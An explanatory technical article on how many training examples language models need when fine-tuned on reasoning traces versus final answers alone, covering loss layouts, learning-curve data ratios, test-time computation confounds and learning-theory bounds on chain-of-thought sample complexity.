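# How many examples language models need when trained on reasoning traces and when trained on answers alone

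## The two ways of training and how their data needs are compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining, and can then adapt it to a task with examples of that task. If the task has a definite answer, as arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions do, the examples can take two forms. Answer-only training pairs each question with its final answer, and the model learns to output that answer directly. Trace training adds a reasoning trace, which is the written intermediate steps that lead from the question to the answer. Older papers call these steps a rationale or a chain of thought.

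A reasoning trace takes more effort to produce than an answer alone. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends largely on sample efficiency, meaning how few training examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Comparing the two methods on this measure takes care because they differ in more than the number of examples.

### Supervised fine-tuning on one problem

Both methods use supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model to reproduce given target texts, one token at a time. Let $x$ be the question and $s$ the target text, with tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$ The loss on one example, in the form that Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, is

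$$\ell(s \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the correct next token given the question and the earlier tokens of the target. A correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gave it 0.99. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss summed over all examples. The loss usually leaves out the question's tokens, which serve only as context. For example, *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026) computes the loss on the response tokens alone.

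GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, shows how the two kinds of training target differ. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Current models solve these problems easily, but the dataset is still useful here because every problem comes with both a written solution and a final answer. Deleting the solutions turns it from a trace dataset into an answer-only one.

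One of its problems, slightly reworded, runs:

> Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get?

For answer-only training, the target is:

> Answer: 6

For trace training, it is:

> Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. There are 12 cookies in a dozen, so she has 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Each of the 16 people gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies. Answer: 6

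People wrote the GSM8K solutions, but a model can write traces too. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes training targets for another model (the student). In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write traces for students as small as 220 million parameters. A teacher can also write answers without traces, so an experiment that compares teacher-written traces with human-written answers changes both who wrote the targets and whether they include traces.

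In older work, "rationale" can also mean highlighted words in the input. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators mark the passages of a film review that supported the label "positive" or "negative". In the cookie problem, an annotator might highlight "2 dozen" and "16 people". This would identify the relevant quantities, but it wouldn't show the model what to do with them or give it steps to write out before answering. Data savings from highlights are therefore poor evidence of how much data free-text steps would save.

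### Four layouts for the target

Given a question $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $y$, there are four common ways to build the training target. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the loss of a combined target is the sum of the losses on its two parts.

| Layout | Loss on one example | Does the model write a trace in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $\ell(y \mid x)$ | No |
| Trace then answer | $\ell(r \mid x) + \ell(y \mid x, r)$ | Yes, before every answer |
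| Answer then trace | $\ell(y \mid x) + \ell(r \mid x, y)$ | Not necessarily: it can stop after the answer |
| Two tasks with prefixes | $\ell(y \mid \text{[label]}, x) + \lambda\,\ell(r \mid \text{[rationale]}, x)$ | No, if the user gives the label prefix |

When the trace comes first, the answer term depends on the trace. Once the model has written "96 / 16 = 6 cookies", producing the final 6 takes little more than copying, so nearly all the difficulty is in the steps. The steps also account for most of the loss. If each word, number and mark counts as one token, 41 of the 44 tokens in the cookie target belong to the trace.

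With the answer first, the answer term is exactly the answer-only loss. The trace can still affect the answer, but only through training, by changing weights that both parts share. The same holds for the two-task layout, which Hsieh and colleagues used. They put a short prefix before each question to tell the model which output to produce, and wrote the total as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

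where each term is an average over the dataset and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the trace task. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back answer-only training.

*SCOTT* (2023), a distillation method, uses the trace-first layout because in the other two layouts, the trace that the model writes has no influence on its answer. However, *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that small early mistakes can grow along a trace. In a problem about sharing cookies, for example, a model that overlooks the "2" in "2 dozen" will write 4 × 12 = 48, then correctly divide that wrong total and give each person 3 cookies. Answer-first models avoid this and respond faster, but they cannot break the problem into parts before answering. The layout therefore matters as much as the data when a paper reports results for "training with rationales".

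### Learning curves and the data ratio

A learning curve plots test accuracy against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an expectation: the average performance over all training sets of size $n$ that one might have drawn. Experimenters approximate this by training on several random subsets of each size and averaging. They should also retune settings such as the learning rate at each size, since the best values can depend strongly on $n$. (Many papers use the same term for a plot of the loss over the course of a single training run, which is a different thing.)

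Let $n_{\text{answer}}(a)$ and $n_{\text{trace}}(a)$ be the smallest numbers of examples at which the two curves reach accuracy $a$. The data ratio is

$$R(a) = \frac{n_{\text{answer}}(a)}{n_{\text{trace}}(a)}.$$

A value of 8 means that answer-only training needs eight times as many examples to get equally far. The following numbers are invented.

| Training examples | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with traces |
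|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 20% |
| 500 | 11% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 45% |
| 4,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 30% | 53% |

$R$ compares how many examples each method needs to reach the same accuracy. To reach 20%, trace training needs 250 examples and answer-only training needs 2,000, so $R(20\%) = 8$. To reach 30%, they need 500 and 8,000, so $R(30\%) = 16$. Because $R$ depends on the accuracy level, quoting it without one is nearly meaningless. Learning curves sometimes cross, so $R$ can also fall below 1. On a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the horizontal distance between the curves is $\log R$, which makes changes in $R$ easy to see.

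Comparing the two methods at a single training-set size does not show how many times more examples one needs than the other. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% after training on full solutions and 5.2% after training on answers alone, but this difference in accuracy does not show how many more answer-only examples the model would have needed to reach 20.6%.

In the invented table, trace training reaches 45% accuracy with 2,000 examples, but answer-only training has not reached it with 8,000, the largest set in the table. The table therefore gives only a lower bound on the ratio, $R(45\%) > 8{,}000 / 2{,}000 = 4$. This bound is smaller than the ratio of 16 at 30% accuracy because the data stop at 8,000 examples, not because answer-only training is catching up. A report should give the bound together with the largest training set tried, the accuracy there,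 and whether accuracy was still rising. If accuracy has levelled off, the true ratio may be infinite, though no finite experiment can establish that.

Le Scao and Rush (2021) ran into this problem in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, which compared fine-tuning with and without a written task prompt. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the version without a prompt never did better than guessing the most common class, so they reported their estimate of how many examples the prompt was worth as a lower bound. The obvious alternative is to extend the flat or slow curve with a fitted formula, but this is risky. Cobbe and colleagues saw no simple logarithmic trend in their GSM8K curves as the data grew. They said only that their largest model would probably need at least a hundred times more data to solve 80% of the problems.

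Some papers report savings in data as a difference rather than a ratio. Le Scao and Rush estimated that a prompt is worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large sentence-inference dataset, by averaging the horizontal gap between the two curves over the accuracies that both reached. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) likewise measures the benefit of pretraining by the extra data that a model trained from scratch would need to reach the same loss. A difference of 3,500 examples matters far more to someone who has 500 than to someone who has 400,000, so ratios are easier to compare across datasets. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses a ratio very close to $R$, except that it matches the two methods on loss instead of accuracy and reads the amounts of data off a fitted curve.

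### What "efficient" can count

$R$ counts labelled examples. A method can do well on that count and badly on training tokens, on computation or on annotation money.

Suppose $R = 8$, so that one cookie problem with its trace is as useful for training as eight similar problems with bare answers. By the same rough count as before, the question has 24 tokens, the bare answer 3 and the full trace target 44. Suppose also, at invented prices, that an answer costs 10 cents to collect and an answer with a trace costs a dollar.

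| What one counts | Eight answer-only examples | One trace example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 8 | **1** |
| Tokens in the targets | **24** | 44 |
| Tokens processed in one training pass, questions included | 216 | **68** |
| Tokens written per question in use | **3** | 44 |
| Annotation money | **80 cents** | 1 dollar |

The lower figure in each row is in bold, and it alternates between the two methods. Trace training needs an eighth as many examples as answer-only training but trains on more target tokens. It processes fewer tokens during training because it reads one question for every eight that answer-only training reads. The trace-trained model then writes about fifteen times as many tokens each time someone uses it. Different prices would reverse the result in the last row.

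Training computation also depends on the number of passes over the data, which can differ between the two methods. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) compares two training methods on subsets of 12,000 to 200,000 examples and, separately, for a fixed amount of training time.

Running a model can be the largest expense if it answers many questions. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that models coding German tumour diagnoses took over 100 times longer per question when they reasoned first, and were no more accurate.

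### The extra computation at test time

The usual comparison of learning curves has a confound. A model trained to write the trace before the answer learns from richer examples, but it also does more computation at test time. On the cookie problem, it writes 41 more tokens before it answers. Each token requires another pass through the network, and later passes can read what earlier ones produced, so 96 is already written down when the model divides by 16. An answer-only model has to get from the question to 6 without writing any intermediate results. A better curve may therefore owe as much to test-time computation as to what the model learned from each example. The calculator in Cobbe and colleagues' setup added to this difference, because it filled in the results of marked equations at test time and a bare answer contains none.

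Writing out reasoning steps can raise a model's accuracy without any change in training. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 36 models gained when prompted to reason in writing. The most accurate model gained 16.0 points over answers that the experimenters forced it to give directly, but only 2.7 over answers that they only requested. The size of the measured gain can therefore depend on how the experimenter builds the direct-answer baseline, and an answer-only curve means little unless the model answers without writing steps first.

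The confound matters for the claim that a model learns more from each example when the example includes a trace, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants an accurate model and finds the running cost acceptable.

One control uses traces only as an auxiliary training target, in the answer-first or the two-task layout. The model writes no trace before it answers, so any gain over answer-only training must come from training on the traces. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested three small students on three multiple-choice commonsense datasets. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA without traces, 67.2% with the trace before the answer and 70.9% with the trace after it, and the order was the same in all nine combinations of student and dataset. Traces therefore helped on these tasks without extra computation at test time, but commonsense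 questions need little step-by-step calculation, so the result may not carry over to problems like Beth's cookies.

The other control replaces the trace with filler text of equal length, such as a row of dots, so the model gets as many extra tokens before the answer but not the trace's content. Wadhwa and colleagues found that putting up to about eleven meaningless tokens before the answer raised GPT-2's accuracy, though never above that of training with traces. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026), padding short traces with fluent text that did no reasoning changed accuracy little. But *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some large models answer more accurately after filler, even without training to use it.

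Filler is an imperfect control. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero. On lists of twelve items, the models reached 100% with filler dots and 66% without them, which is near chance. But they learned to use the dots only when the training data also contained traces whose steps did not depend on one another. Models trained on filler alone, with slightly longer lists, did no better than models that answered immediately. A failure with filler may therefore mean only that the model never learned to use it. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) adds that such tokens alter the training itself, even when they are absent at test time. Filler of the same length as a trace also does not allow the same computation, because a model can write down an intermediate result such as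 "96" and build on it, but a dot stores no result. If training on traces beats training on filler of the same length, the traces may have taught the model more, or they may only have let it work in sequence during the test.

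## What learning theory says about the number of examples needed

Learning theorists can remove test-time computation as a confound by assuming that both learners choose from the same set of programs. Either learner may then end up with a program that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and only the training examples differ. Under this assumption, traces can reduce the number of examples needed by a large factor. That factor depends on how often a wrong program would produce different steps from the right one, and on the number of steps.

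### The standard guarantee

Most of this theory uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Questions arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and an unknown rule $h_\star$ gives the right answer to each. The learner sees $m$ questions with their answers and picks a rule from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of rules it can choose from. In the simplest version, called the realizable setting, $h_\star$ is in $\mathcal{H}$.

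The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of new questions that the chosen rule may get wrong, and $\delta$ is the largest allowed probability that a training set leads to a rule that gets more than this share wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of training sets must lead to a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of questions. The sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples $m$ that achieves this.

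Sample complexity grows with the size of the class, because a larger class contains more wrong rules that might fit the training data by chance. If the class is infinite, theorists use its VC dimension $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) instead of its size. For yes/no questions, $d$ is the largest number of questions that the class can answer in every possible pattern. For example, the class of rules of the form "yes if the number is at least $t$" has $d = 1$, because some rule gives yes and another gives no to any single number, but no rule gives yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger.

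The classical result, in the form that Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, give it, is

$$m = \Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor, in both directions". The $\varepsilon$ in the denominator comes from how rarely answers expose a nearly correct rule. If a rule is wrong on 1% of questions, a learner has to see about 100 answers, on average, before one of them rules it out.

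### How much information a trace adds

In one kind of word problem, Beth bakes $a$ batches of $b$ cookies and shares them equally among $c$ people. The right rule for finding each person's share multiplies $a$ by $b$ and then divides by $c$. A wrong rule divides $b$ by $c$ first, drops any remainder, and then multiplies by $a$. For 4 batches of 24 cookies and 8 people, both rules give 12. For 16 people, the right rule gives 6 and the wrong one gives 4, because 24 / 16 rounds down to 1.

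Suppose $b$ is divisible by $c$ in 99 problems out of 100. The right and wrong rules then give different answers in only one problem out of 100, but their traces differ in every problem, because the right rule multiplies first ("4 × 24 = 96") and the wrong one divides first ("24 / 8 = 3").

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this observation into a measure of what traces are worth. Each rule $h$ in their framework produces both a trace and an answer. For a wrong rule $h$, they define

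$$I(h_\star, h) = -\log \Pr_x\big[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same trace and the same answer on } x\,\big],$$

using natural logarithms. The less often the two rules match, the larger this number is. The trace information of the whole class at error level $\varepsilon$ is the smallest such value among the rules that a learner needs to exclude:

$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf\{\, I(h_\star, h) : h \in \mathcal{H},\ h \text{ gives a wrong answer on more than a share } \varepsilon \text{ of questions} \,\}.$$

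The minimum matters because a sufficient training set must exclude every such rule, including the one whose traces look most like the correct ones.

For a finite class, a short proof uses $I(\varepsilon)$ to derive a sufficient number of examples. The learner may return any rule that reproduces every trace and answer in the training set, and the proof bounds the chance that some bad rule does so.

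1. Fix one bad rule $h$, with answer error above $\varepsilon$. By the definition of $I(h_\star, h)$, it matches $h_\star$ on a random question with probability $e^{-I(h_\star, h)}$, which is at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$.
2. The $m$ training questions are independent, so $h$ matches on all of them with probability at most $e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$.
3. The class has at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad rules. The probability that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most $|\mathcal{H}|\, e^{-m I(\varepsilon)}$.
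4. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

The same steps work when training on answers alone. A bad rule matches an answer with probability below $1 - \varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, so $\varepsilon$ replaces $I(\varepsilon)$ in the denominator.

Suppose the class has $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The numerator is $13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86$. Training on answers alone then requires $16.86 / 0.01$, or 1,686, examples. If $I(0.01) = 0.5$, training on traces requires $16.86 / 0.5$, or 34. Traces need not be very distinctive for $I(0.01)$ to be 0.5, because the bad rule that is hardest to exclude can still reproduce both the trace and the answer on $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of questions.

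In slides on the work, Altabaa and colleagues interpret $I(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ as the number of answer-only examples that one trace example is worth. In the case above, it is 50. But 1,686 and 34 are both upper bounds, so dividing them does not give the true data ratio $R$. Altabaa and colleagues also proved a lower bound: with fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ examples, some rule with error $\varepsilon$ or more still fits them all with probability at least $\delta$. This comes to 6 examples with traces and, if the class contains a rule with error just over 1%, about 298 without. Together, the bounds place $R$ between about 9 and 280.

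Trace information is never below $\varepsilon$, because matching both the trace and the answer is at least as hard as matching the answer alone. Traces therefore cannot make this bound worse in the realizable setting. They add nothing if the trace and the answer vary independently across the class, so that knowing the steps a rule produces doesn't help to determine its answers. If every trace revealed the whole rule, $I$ would be infinite and one example would be enough.

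Altabaa and colleagues also model annotators' mistakes by replacing a share $e$ of the trace-and-answer pairs with random ones. They prove a second lower bound, in which trace information is multiplied by a factor that shrinks as $e$ grows. With 1,000 possible pairs, the factor is 11.4 at 1% noise and, by the same formula, about 3.5 at 50% noise. The minimum number of examples under this bound therefore grows by at most a factor of about three as noise rises from 1% to 50%. Because this is only a lower bound, the number of examples actually needed could grow by more.

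### Two simulations

Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on two classes small enough to search exhaustively. In both, the learner chose at random among all rules that fit the training data, so the results did not depend on how well a training procedure worked.

The rules in one class were finite automata. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a few states, and accepts the string if the automaton finishes in a particular state. The answer is whether it accepts the string, and the trace lists the states it passes through. For random strings of ten symbols, the ratio of trace information to error predicted that traces would cut the number of examples needed for zero error about 600-fold. Across 500 repetitions at each training-set size, the observed reduction was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

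The predicted saving grew quickly with string length, because a longer run passes through more of the automaton's transitions. When the experimenters revealed only the first few states of each run, the predicted saving rose with each additional state but began to level off, so the early part of the trace held most of the useful information.

The other class consisted of iterated linear thresholds. Each rule computes the next bit from a weighted sum of the previous eight, writing 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. It repeats this 16 times, and the last bit is the answer. The theory predicted a 6-fold saving in examples, and the simulation showed about 5-fold.

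The hundredfold difference between the two classes shows that little can be said about traces in general. In the threshold class, even the most accurate wrong rule answered about 5% of questions incorrectly, so fairly few examples with answers alone were enough to exclude the wrong rules. The trace information was about 0.32, meaning that the most similar wrong rule differed from the right one in its trace or answer on roughly 27% of questions, a modest improvement on 5%.

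### How the length of the trace matters

Trace information treats the trace as an extra label that could come from any source. A language model produces its trace by applying the same weights for each new token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models this process. In its framework, a rule is a next-token generator $f$, a function that takes a string and returns one token. Starting from the question $x$, the model appends $f(x)$, applies $f$ to the longer string, and continues for $T$ steps. The last generated token is the answer and the earlier generated tokens are the trace.

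A learner trained on traces sees all $T$ tokens, while one trained on answers alone sees only the last. At test time, both have to predict only the last token, and both may return a generator that runs for $T$ steps. Ordinary answer-only training allows no intermediate steps, so this setup is more favorable to learning from answers alone.

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of generators, with tokens limited to 0 and 1. Leaving out smaller terms, Joshi and colleagues proved that

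$$m_{\text{trace}} = O\!\left(\frac{d \log T}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad m_{\text{answer}} = O\!\left(\frac{d\,T}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Both rates follow from a counting argument. On $n$ strings, a class of VC dimension $d$ can behave in at most about $(en/d)^d$ different ways, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of this count. When the learner sees $m$ full traces, the behaviour of $f$ matters on only $mT$ strings, one for each step of each trace, so the logarithm is about $d \log(mT/d)$, which grows only slowly with $T$. When the steps are hidden, each question could have led to any of $2^T$ continuations, so up to $m \cdot 2^T$ strings matter and the logarithm grows in proportion to $dT$.

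The linear rate cannot be improved in general. For every $d$ and $T$, the same paper gives a class on which any learner with fewer than $dT/2$ answers has an error of at least 25% with probability at least 0.8.

Hanneke and colleagues give an especially simple class of this kind. Each generator contains a secret, endless sequence of bits. If its input matches the beginning of the sequence, it outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This class has VC dimension 1, so learning to predict a single token is easy. If the secret sequence begins with $T$ zeros and the questions are strings of one to $T$ zeros, then after $T$ steps the answer to a question of $k$ zeros is the secret bit at position $k + T$. The answers to different questions are unrelated, so a learner that sees only answers has to memorise them one at a time.

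The trace for a question of $k$ zeros also contains the answers to all shorter questions, so the learner only needs to have seen one fairly long question. If all questions are equally likely and coin flips set the secret bits, the following numbers of examples bring the average error down to 1%.

| Steps $T$ | Answers alone | With traces | Data ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 390 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 48 | 81 |
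| 10,000 | 39,100 | 49 | 800 |

The trace column never goes above 49, however long the traces are, which suggests that the $\log T$ in the earlier bound might be unnecessary. In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every binary class with finite VC dimension, a suitable learner needs a number of traces that does not depend on $T$. Their proof treats each trace as $T$ ordinary next-token examples and shows that a small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct a good predictor.

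For answers alone, they found that the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear. They obtained the intermediate rates by limiting which positions in the secret sequence can hold a 1, so that the learner has to memorise only those positions. If the permitted positions are spaced like the square numbers, for example, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. They also proved that no single measure of a class, comparable to VC dimension, can both determine whether growth will be slower than linear and bound its rate. Long traces therefore do not guarantee a large data ratio. Answers alone may be nearly as good as traces in a class where the final answer hardly depends on the intermediate steps.

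If the size of a finite class is measured only by counting its members, the bounds of Joshi and colleagues give the same $\log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon$ with and without traces. Altabaa and colleagues point out that in this line of work, traces help by reducing the complexity of the class, which is the numerator of the bound, while $\varepsilon$ stays in the denominator. Trace information changes the denominator. A real task could benefit in both ways.

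### Sharper rates and simpler learners

The April bound had a price. In place of $\log T$ it contained a factor called the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than $d$. In July 2026, Li, in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), removed that factor as well. For binary tokens, his bound is

$$m_{\text{trace}} = O\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

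which is the classical rate for learning to predict one token. For larger vocabularies, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, a counterpart of VC dimension for more than two labels, replaces $d$. No learner can do better in general, because a trace of length one is already an ordinary learning problem. The result is also stronger than the task requires, since it covers getting the whole trace right and not only the answer.

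Li's learner is impractical because, for each new question, it has to build a graph of every trace that any generator in the class could produce on that question and the training questions. In November 2026, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser reached the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. They train several generators on random resamples of the data, each fitting all its traces exactly, and let them vote on every token. About $\log_2(2T/\delta)$ generators are enough, which is 16 for traces of $T = 1{,}000$ steps and $\delta = 0.05$.

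Voting helps because a single generator has to be right at every step, so each extra step is another chance for it to fail. A vote only needs most generators to be right at each step, and different ones may fail at different steps. Li proved that for some classes, the $\log T$ penalty can still apply to a single generator that fits all the training traces. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single model, so the original bound of Joshi and colleagues may describe it better than the newer ones. The penalty is small in any case, because going from 100 steps to 10,000 only doubles $\log T$.

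Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), let an adversary choose the questions one by one instead of drawing them at random. They count the mistakes that the learner makes before it finds the rule. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes that even the best learner cannot avoid in ordinary online learning. When this dimension is finite, the number of mistakes does not depend on $T$ if the learner sees traces, and grows at most logarithmically in $T$ if it sees only answers.

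For linear thresholds over the last $d$ bits, however, the best learner makes on the order of $d^2$ mistakes whether or not it sees the traces, because an adversary can choose questions whose traces reveal little. Traces may therefore not reduce the number of examples needed for a stream of questions selected to be difficult, even if they do for randomly drawn examples.

### When the model generates at random

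Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to different traces and answers. A trace then gives only one random outcome at each step, not the probabilities behind it. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (August 2026), Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel asked how many examples a learner needs to estimate the probability that the last token is a 1. They measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far estimated probabilities are from the true ones.

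Their main comparison limits how much worse answers alone can be. For every class,

$$m_{\text{answer}}(\varepsilon) \le C\,\frac{T}{\varepsilon}\,\big(1 + m_{\text{trace}}(c\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $C$ and $c$ are fixed constants. The trace requirement on the right is for a somewhat stricter accuracy than the answer requirement on the left. This difference turns out to be essential. If both sides had to use exactly the same accuracy, no such limit would exist: the authors constructed classes whose data ratio exceeds any chosen multiple of $T/\varepsilon$.

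With 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit allows a ratio of 10,000 times a constant. Some specially built classes come close to the limit, but the gap is smaller for a more natural class, in which a logistic function of the last $d$ tokens sets the probability of the next one. For traces of $d^2$ steps, this class requires at most about $d/\varepsilon$ examples with traces and about $d^2/\varepsilon$ without, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$, traces would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor on the order of 100.

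### When fitting the traces does harm

These results all assume that some rule in the class exactly reproduces the training data or the distribution behind it. In the agnostic setting, theorists drop this assumption and require only that the learner's error be within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's error. Training on traces can then do harm, because a class may contain a rule that gets every answer right but no rule that produces the traces.

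Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which some rule in the class makes no errors on answers, but every rule gets every trace wrong. This could happen if annotators ended each trace with the time of day, which can't be predicted from the question. A learner that minimises the number of mismatched traces may then return any rule, because all of them have a mismatch rate of 100%, and more data won't break the tie. If the learner ignored the traces and fitted the answers, it would have the usual guarantee, with a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

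For less extreme cases, they proved a general bound. Let the excess trace error of a rule be how much more often it mismatches the trace or the answer than the best rule for that purpose does, and let the excess answer error be the same for answers alone. Define

$$\tilde I(\varepsilon) = \inf\{\, \text{excess trace error of } h : \text{excess answer error of } h \ge \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A learner that minimises trace error then needs

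$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{trace}} + \log(1/\delta)}{\tilde I(\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

examples, where $d_{\text{trace}}$ is the VC dimension of the class's trace errors. The square is normal for agnostic learning, where answers alone require a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Because the factor is an inverse square, the bound depends strongly on how well the model class fits the traces. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor for answers alone is 10,000. With traces, the factor is 100 if every rule with poor answers has an excess trace error of at least 0.1, but a million if some such rule has an excess of only 0.001. In the time-of-day example, $\tilde I$ is zero, so the bound is infinite.

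Supervised fine-tuning tolerates unpredictable steps better than this learner does. In the theorem, a trace is wrong if any part of it is wrong, whereas the fine-tuning loss is a sum over tokens. An unpredictable time of day therefore adds a fixed amount to the loss but doesn't stop the model from learning from the other tokens. The underlying problem can still occur in practice. A small model may use its limited capacity on steps it cannot learn to write, and experiments on some tasks have found lower accuracy with traces than without. The harm also comes from fitting the traces, since a learner that has them can always ignore them. Altabaa and colleagues suggest looking for methods that balance the two errors, but leave this as an open problem.

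### A few traces and many answers

A dataset often has many answers and few traces. The finite-class proof extends to this case with one change. A bad rule now has to survive both kinds of example, so the probability that it does is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m_{\text{answer}}} \cdot e^{-I(\varepsilon)\, m_{\text{trace}}}$, where $m_{\text{answer}}$ and $m_{\text{trace}}$ are now the numbers of each kind in the one dataset. The guarantee holds as soon as

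$$\varepsilon\, m_{\text{answer}} + I(\varepsilon)\, m_{\text{trace}} \ge \log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta).$$

With the earlier numbers, the right-hand side is 16.86, each answer contributes 0.01 and each trace contributes 0.5. Half of the 34 traces can therefore be replaced with 836 answers. Under this bound, a trace is worth 50 answers however many of each are already in the training set. The first few traces or answers are not especially valuable, so a mixture has no advantage in itself, though it is useful when one kind of example runs out.

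A learner may need far fewer traces if it can choose which questions receive them. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026), the learner starts with a large set of answers and requests traces in small batches. It trains a predictor on each batch and combines the predictors by boosting, which builds one accurate predictor from several weak ones. The number of answers still grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. But the size of each batch does not depend on $\varepsilon$, and the number of batches grows only about as fast as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% would thus require about 100 times as many answers but only a modest number of additional traces.

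This result holds only if each batch comes from a single source with a consistent way of reasoning, although the source can change between batches. It is also limited by the batch size, which depends on the VC dimension of the answer-only problem and so can grow with the length of the trace.

### What the theorems leave out

The bounds are of little use for predicting how many examples a real language model needs. A model with a billion 16-bit weights belongs to a class of $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible models. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the finite-class bound is about 1.1 trillion examples with answers alone, or 22 billion with traces if $I = 0.5$. Yet Cobbe and colleagues obtained useful results by fine-tuning a larger model on 7,500 problems.

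Much of the discrepancy comes from pretraining, which none of these bounds includes. A pretrained model starts closer to some rules than to others. We can represent this with a prior $\pi$, which assigns each rule a probability, and a learner that picks the most probable rule that fits the data. The term $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ then becomes $\log(1/\pi(h_\star))$. In the example with $2^{20}$ rules, suppose pretraining gives the right rule $h_\star$ a prior probability of one in a thousand. The requirement drops from 1,686 to 991 answers, or from 34 to 20 traces. Both fall by the same proportion, so this simple model predicts that pretraining reduces the number of examples needed without changing the ratio of answers to traces. Real pretraining may also make some wrong rules so improbable that they no longer matter. If only traces could have excluded those rules, the ratio would change too.

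The theorems also assume that the learner can find a rule that fits the data. Fine-tuning searches for one by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time and may not succeed. For some classes of rules, finding a good one from answers alone would take an infeasible amount of computation, even with enough examples. Bounds on the number of examples can therefore understate the practical advantage of traces.

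The most restrictive assumption may be that each question has only one correct trace. Beth's problem can also be solved by dividing first, as long as the remainder is kept: each person gets 24 / 16 = 1.5 cookies from each batch, and 4 × 1.5 = 6. But if the annotator multiplied first, a learner that accepts only rules matching every trace would reject a rule that divides first. If the training set contains both methods, the class may contain no rule that fits every trace.

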